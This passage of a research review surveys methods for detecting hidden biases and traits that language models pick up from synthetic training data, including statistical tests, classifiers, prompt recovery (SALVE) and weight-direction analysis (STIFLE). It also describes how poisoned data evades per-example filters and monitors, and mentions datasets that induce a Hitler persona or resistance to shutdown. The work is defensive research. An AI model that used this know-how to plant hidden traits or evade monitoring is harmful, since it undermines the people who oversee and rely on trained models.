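Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences on the data and concluded that none reliably stops the attack. They call the reductions from paraphrasing marginal, but paraphrasing more than halved the effect on GPT-4.1 mini for three of the four subjects.

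Filters did worse. A test for unusual word frequencies and a language-model judge each flagged less than 6% of the biased answers, even in versions built with knowledge of how the attack worked. The versions built without that knowledge flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of clean answers.

The researchers also trained a small classifier on real examples of the attack. It sorted single answers into five classes, clean or one of the four subjects, and was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Deleting every answer it didn't class as clean stopped the attack for only one subject, Stalin.

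A classifier this weak on single answers can still be nearly perfect on a whole dataset. If it is equally accurate on every class, it would label about 300 of 1,000 answers from the pro-UK dataset as pro-UK, but only about 175 of 1,000 clean answers, give or take 12. Draganov and colleagues used the classifier only to choose answers for deletion, so its failure shows that the influence is hard to locate, but not that it is hard to detect. The pooled test would still require examples of the same attack with the same subject.

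They also found that the strength of the attack depended on the share of biased answers, not their number, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Under the square-root law, an attacker must slant a smaller share of a larger dataset to stay hidden. An attacker who needs a constant share can't do this, so a pooled test gets stronger as the dataset grows.

Draganov and colleagues also questioned the trained models directly. A judge concluded that "something is off" in every test of a model subjected to the ordinary version of the attack, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. Questioning worked much less well when the trait appeared only after a trigger phrase.

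### Harmless facts that add up

Some datasets have a meaning that readers can see only by considering the examples together. Betley and colleagues described several in December 2025 under the name "weird generalization". Training on outdated names for birds made a model behave as if it were the nineteenth century. Another dataset contained individually harmless facts that fitted Adolf Hitler, and a model trained on them took on a Hitler persona.

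These are easy to detect for someone who knows what to look for. Draganov and colleagues gave a language-model judge a description of the attack, and it caught every example in the Hitler dataset and in another about Israeli dishes, with a false positive rate below 0.1%. Their word-frequency test caught all the Hitler examples but none about dishes.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, tested readers who had less information. They built 6,575 datasets of about 150 examples, each of which made a model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. In their main study, 21 machine-learning researchers read some of the datasets and guessed which of the eight behaviours each one made more likely.

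| Reader | Named any behaviour the dataset caused | Named the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 50% | 12.5% |
| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The middle column overstates how well all the readers did, because most datasets caused several behaviours. A reader who answered "resisting shutdown" every time would have scored about 67%. The last column shows more clearly that the language model detected much that the researchers missed. Neither column gives a false positive rate, because every dataset in the study had a side effect and the readers knew it.

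### Testing a dataset for a suspected bias

*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) presents a directed test for whole datasets. The data were stories and code written by models with a hidden prejudice about religion, race, income or gender. Filters had removed every reference to the group concerned, but models trained on the data still became more prejudiced.

The tester writes a sentence that states the suspected prejudice and measures how much it raises the log-probability of the texts, averaged over the whole dataset. This measure is similar to Shah and colleagues' MDCL score. The tester then repeats the measurement with 20 sentences of the same form on neutral subjects, such as volcanoes. If the suspected sentence scores more than three standard deviations above the average of the 20, the tester flags the dataset.

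| Datasets | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Prejudice about religion | 6 of 6 |
| About race | 5 of 6 |
| About income | 3 of 6 |
| About gender | 1 of 6 |
| No prejudice | 0 of 12 |

The 20 neutral sentences give the test its null distribution, so the tester doesn't need a collection of innocent texts as a baseline. Getting that baseline has been the main obstacle for every other directed test. The false positive rate remains uncertain. The test flagged none of 12 clean datasets, but a test that wrongly flags 22% of clean datasets would still have about a 5% chance of that result. The tester must also suspect the right prejudice and have the model that wrote the data, since scoring with a model from another family produced false alarms on neutral data.

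### Looking inside the model

Hadley and Gultepe tried to find the trait in a model's internal activations. They ran 512 number sequences from a biased teacher and 512 from an unbiased one through the original model and compared the average activations. The difference did not resemble the direction that represents the teacher's favourite animal, and adding the difference to the model's activations didn't produce a coherent preference.

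The researchers had some success with gradients, which show how training on the sequences would change the activations. In Gemma, and less clearly in Llama, the gradients tended to point towards the right animal. This worked when the researchers had created the teacher's bias by adding a vector to its activations, but not when they had used written instructions. They also had the correct directions for comparison, and concede that they would probably not have recognised the animals without them.

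The audit measures similarity and doesn't classify sequences as biased or unbiased, so it has no detection rate or false positive rate. Its failure also doesn't rule out detecting the bias from activations, because Hadley and Gultepe looked for a recognisable animal and didn't test whether the activations could separate the biased sequences from the unbiased ones in some other way.

### Putting the hidden trait into words

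In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) start from the fact that when a teacher model gets its trait from a written prompt, no other prompt makes its output more probable on average. An auditor could therefore search for the prompt that makes the output most probable and read it to identify the trait.

Anyone who has the teacher's prompt would need only a few sequences to recognise the teacher. In datasets of 10,000 number sequences, the average surprise per token was 0.410 under that prompt and 0.516 under the model's default prompt. Over 100 tokens, the difference adds up to 10.6, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 40,000.

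Finding the prompt is the hard part because there are so many possible prompts. Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, first replaces the prompt with 128 adjustable vectors and tunes them to make the data as probable as possible. It then has the model repeat its system prompt, which puts the vectors into words. The model generates many versions of each sentence, and SALVE keeps those that make the data most probable.

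They ran each method five times on datasets for four animals.

| Prompt | Surprise per token | Runs that named the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own | 0.410 | |
| Found by SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 |
| Found by LARGO, an earlier method that also has the model put vectors into words | 0.445 | 17 of 20 |
| Found by GBDA, which searches for strings of tokens | 0.452 | 0 of 20 |
| Default | 0.516 | |

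GBDA's prompts were gibberish but explained the data almost as well as LARGO's. Much of the difference between the teacher's output and normal output therefore seems to have little to do with the specific animal. An auditor can detect that a dataset is odd well before finding a readable explanation for it.

SALVE requires no guess about the trait, but in this experiment it used the same model that had written the numbers. Hu and colleagues also tried it on data that other models could audit. From a collection of 740,000 pairs of better and worse answers, they selected 25,000 to encourage either flattery or malice. A language model read the prompts SALVE recovered and guessed the data's effect. For almost all of the five models tested, at least one of three runs gave a prompt from which the guesses were usually right. The success rate was close to zero for random selections from the same collection.

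That is encouraging but isn't quite a false positive rate, because wrongly detecting some other trait wouldn't have counted. SALVE's prompts can also include invented details. For example, one that correctly revealed flattery also included the phrase "very judgmental about carbs".

### Finding a trait that nobody suspects

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, pool whole datasets instead of individual examples. Their method, STIFLE, assumes one teacher has produced several datasets on different tasks, such as number sequences, code and news summaries. A trait should affect all the datasets in much the same way, while the skills they teach vary by task.

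The auditor trains a separate copy of the original model on each dataset and records how its weights change. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average change and $S$ the matrix of variances and covariances between datasets, the estimated direction of the trait is proportional to

$$S^{-1}\bar\Delta .$$

When two directions vary independently, this amounts to dividing the average change along each by its variance. Here is an invented example with three datasets:

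| | Change in each dataset | Average | Variance | Average ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 | 1 | 0.0067 | 150 |
| Skill | 2, 5, 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The skill dominates the average, but the trait dominates after the division because the datasets agree about it.

Egan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with ten datasets of 10,000 examples for each animal. They calculated the direction from nine datasets and applied it to a model trained on the tenth. Removing the right amount of the direction eliminated the preference for the animal with almost no loss of skill. Greatly amplifying it made the model mention the animal when answering unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France, so an auditor could discover the trait without already suspecting it.

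The method needs datasets correctly grouped by teacher, though it doesn't need a suspicion to start from. It always returns some direction, even if the teacher has no trait to find, so a person has to amplify the result and judge it. A harmless habit that runs through all the teacher's writing would presumably show up in the same way. The main experiments applied the method only to teachers with a trait, so its false positive rate is unknown.

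### Texts that the target reads once

The strangest of these signals are probably no threat to a model that only reads. Number sequences change a student through training, which adjusts its weights a little with every example. When a model reads a text once, its weights stay fixed, and Shah and colleagues find that this shifts the influence to features of the wording that people can read. Even in training, when they selected the most influential examples, English text passed a preference from a larger Qwen model to a smaller one, but number sequences, which are harder for people to read, didn't.

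The case for pooling carries over, because the slanted examples that Shah and colleagues gave to the Gemini models had all passed a monitor that checked them one at a time. Scoring them together would have been an obvious improvement, though nobody has shown that it would have caught them.

For web pages, the monitor would have to store the pages it reads and test them in groups, by publisher or by product. If detection takes 62 pages, the target will have read 61 of them before the alarm, but the monitor can still block the rest of the campaign and warn people about earlier decisions.

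The dataset audits would be hard to apply to a collection of web pages, because many different people and models write them. Cho and colleagues' test gave false alarms when the scoring model was unrelated to the writer. SALVE searches for a single prompt behind the data, and STIFLE requires several large datasets from one source.

Counting excess words needs none of this. A monitor could track how often reviews of coffee grinders use words that favour Bellwood and look for a sudden rise. The rise might mean that a manipulation campaign has begun, or that Bellwood has released a better grinder.
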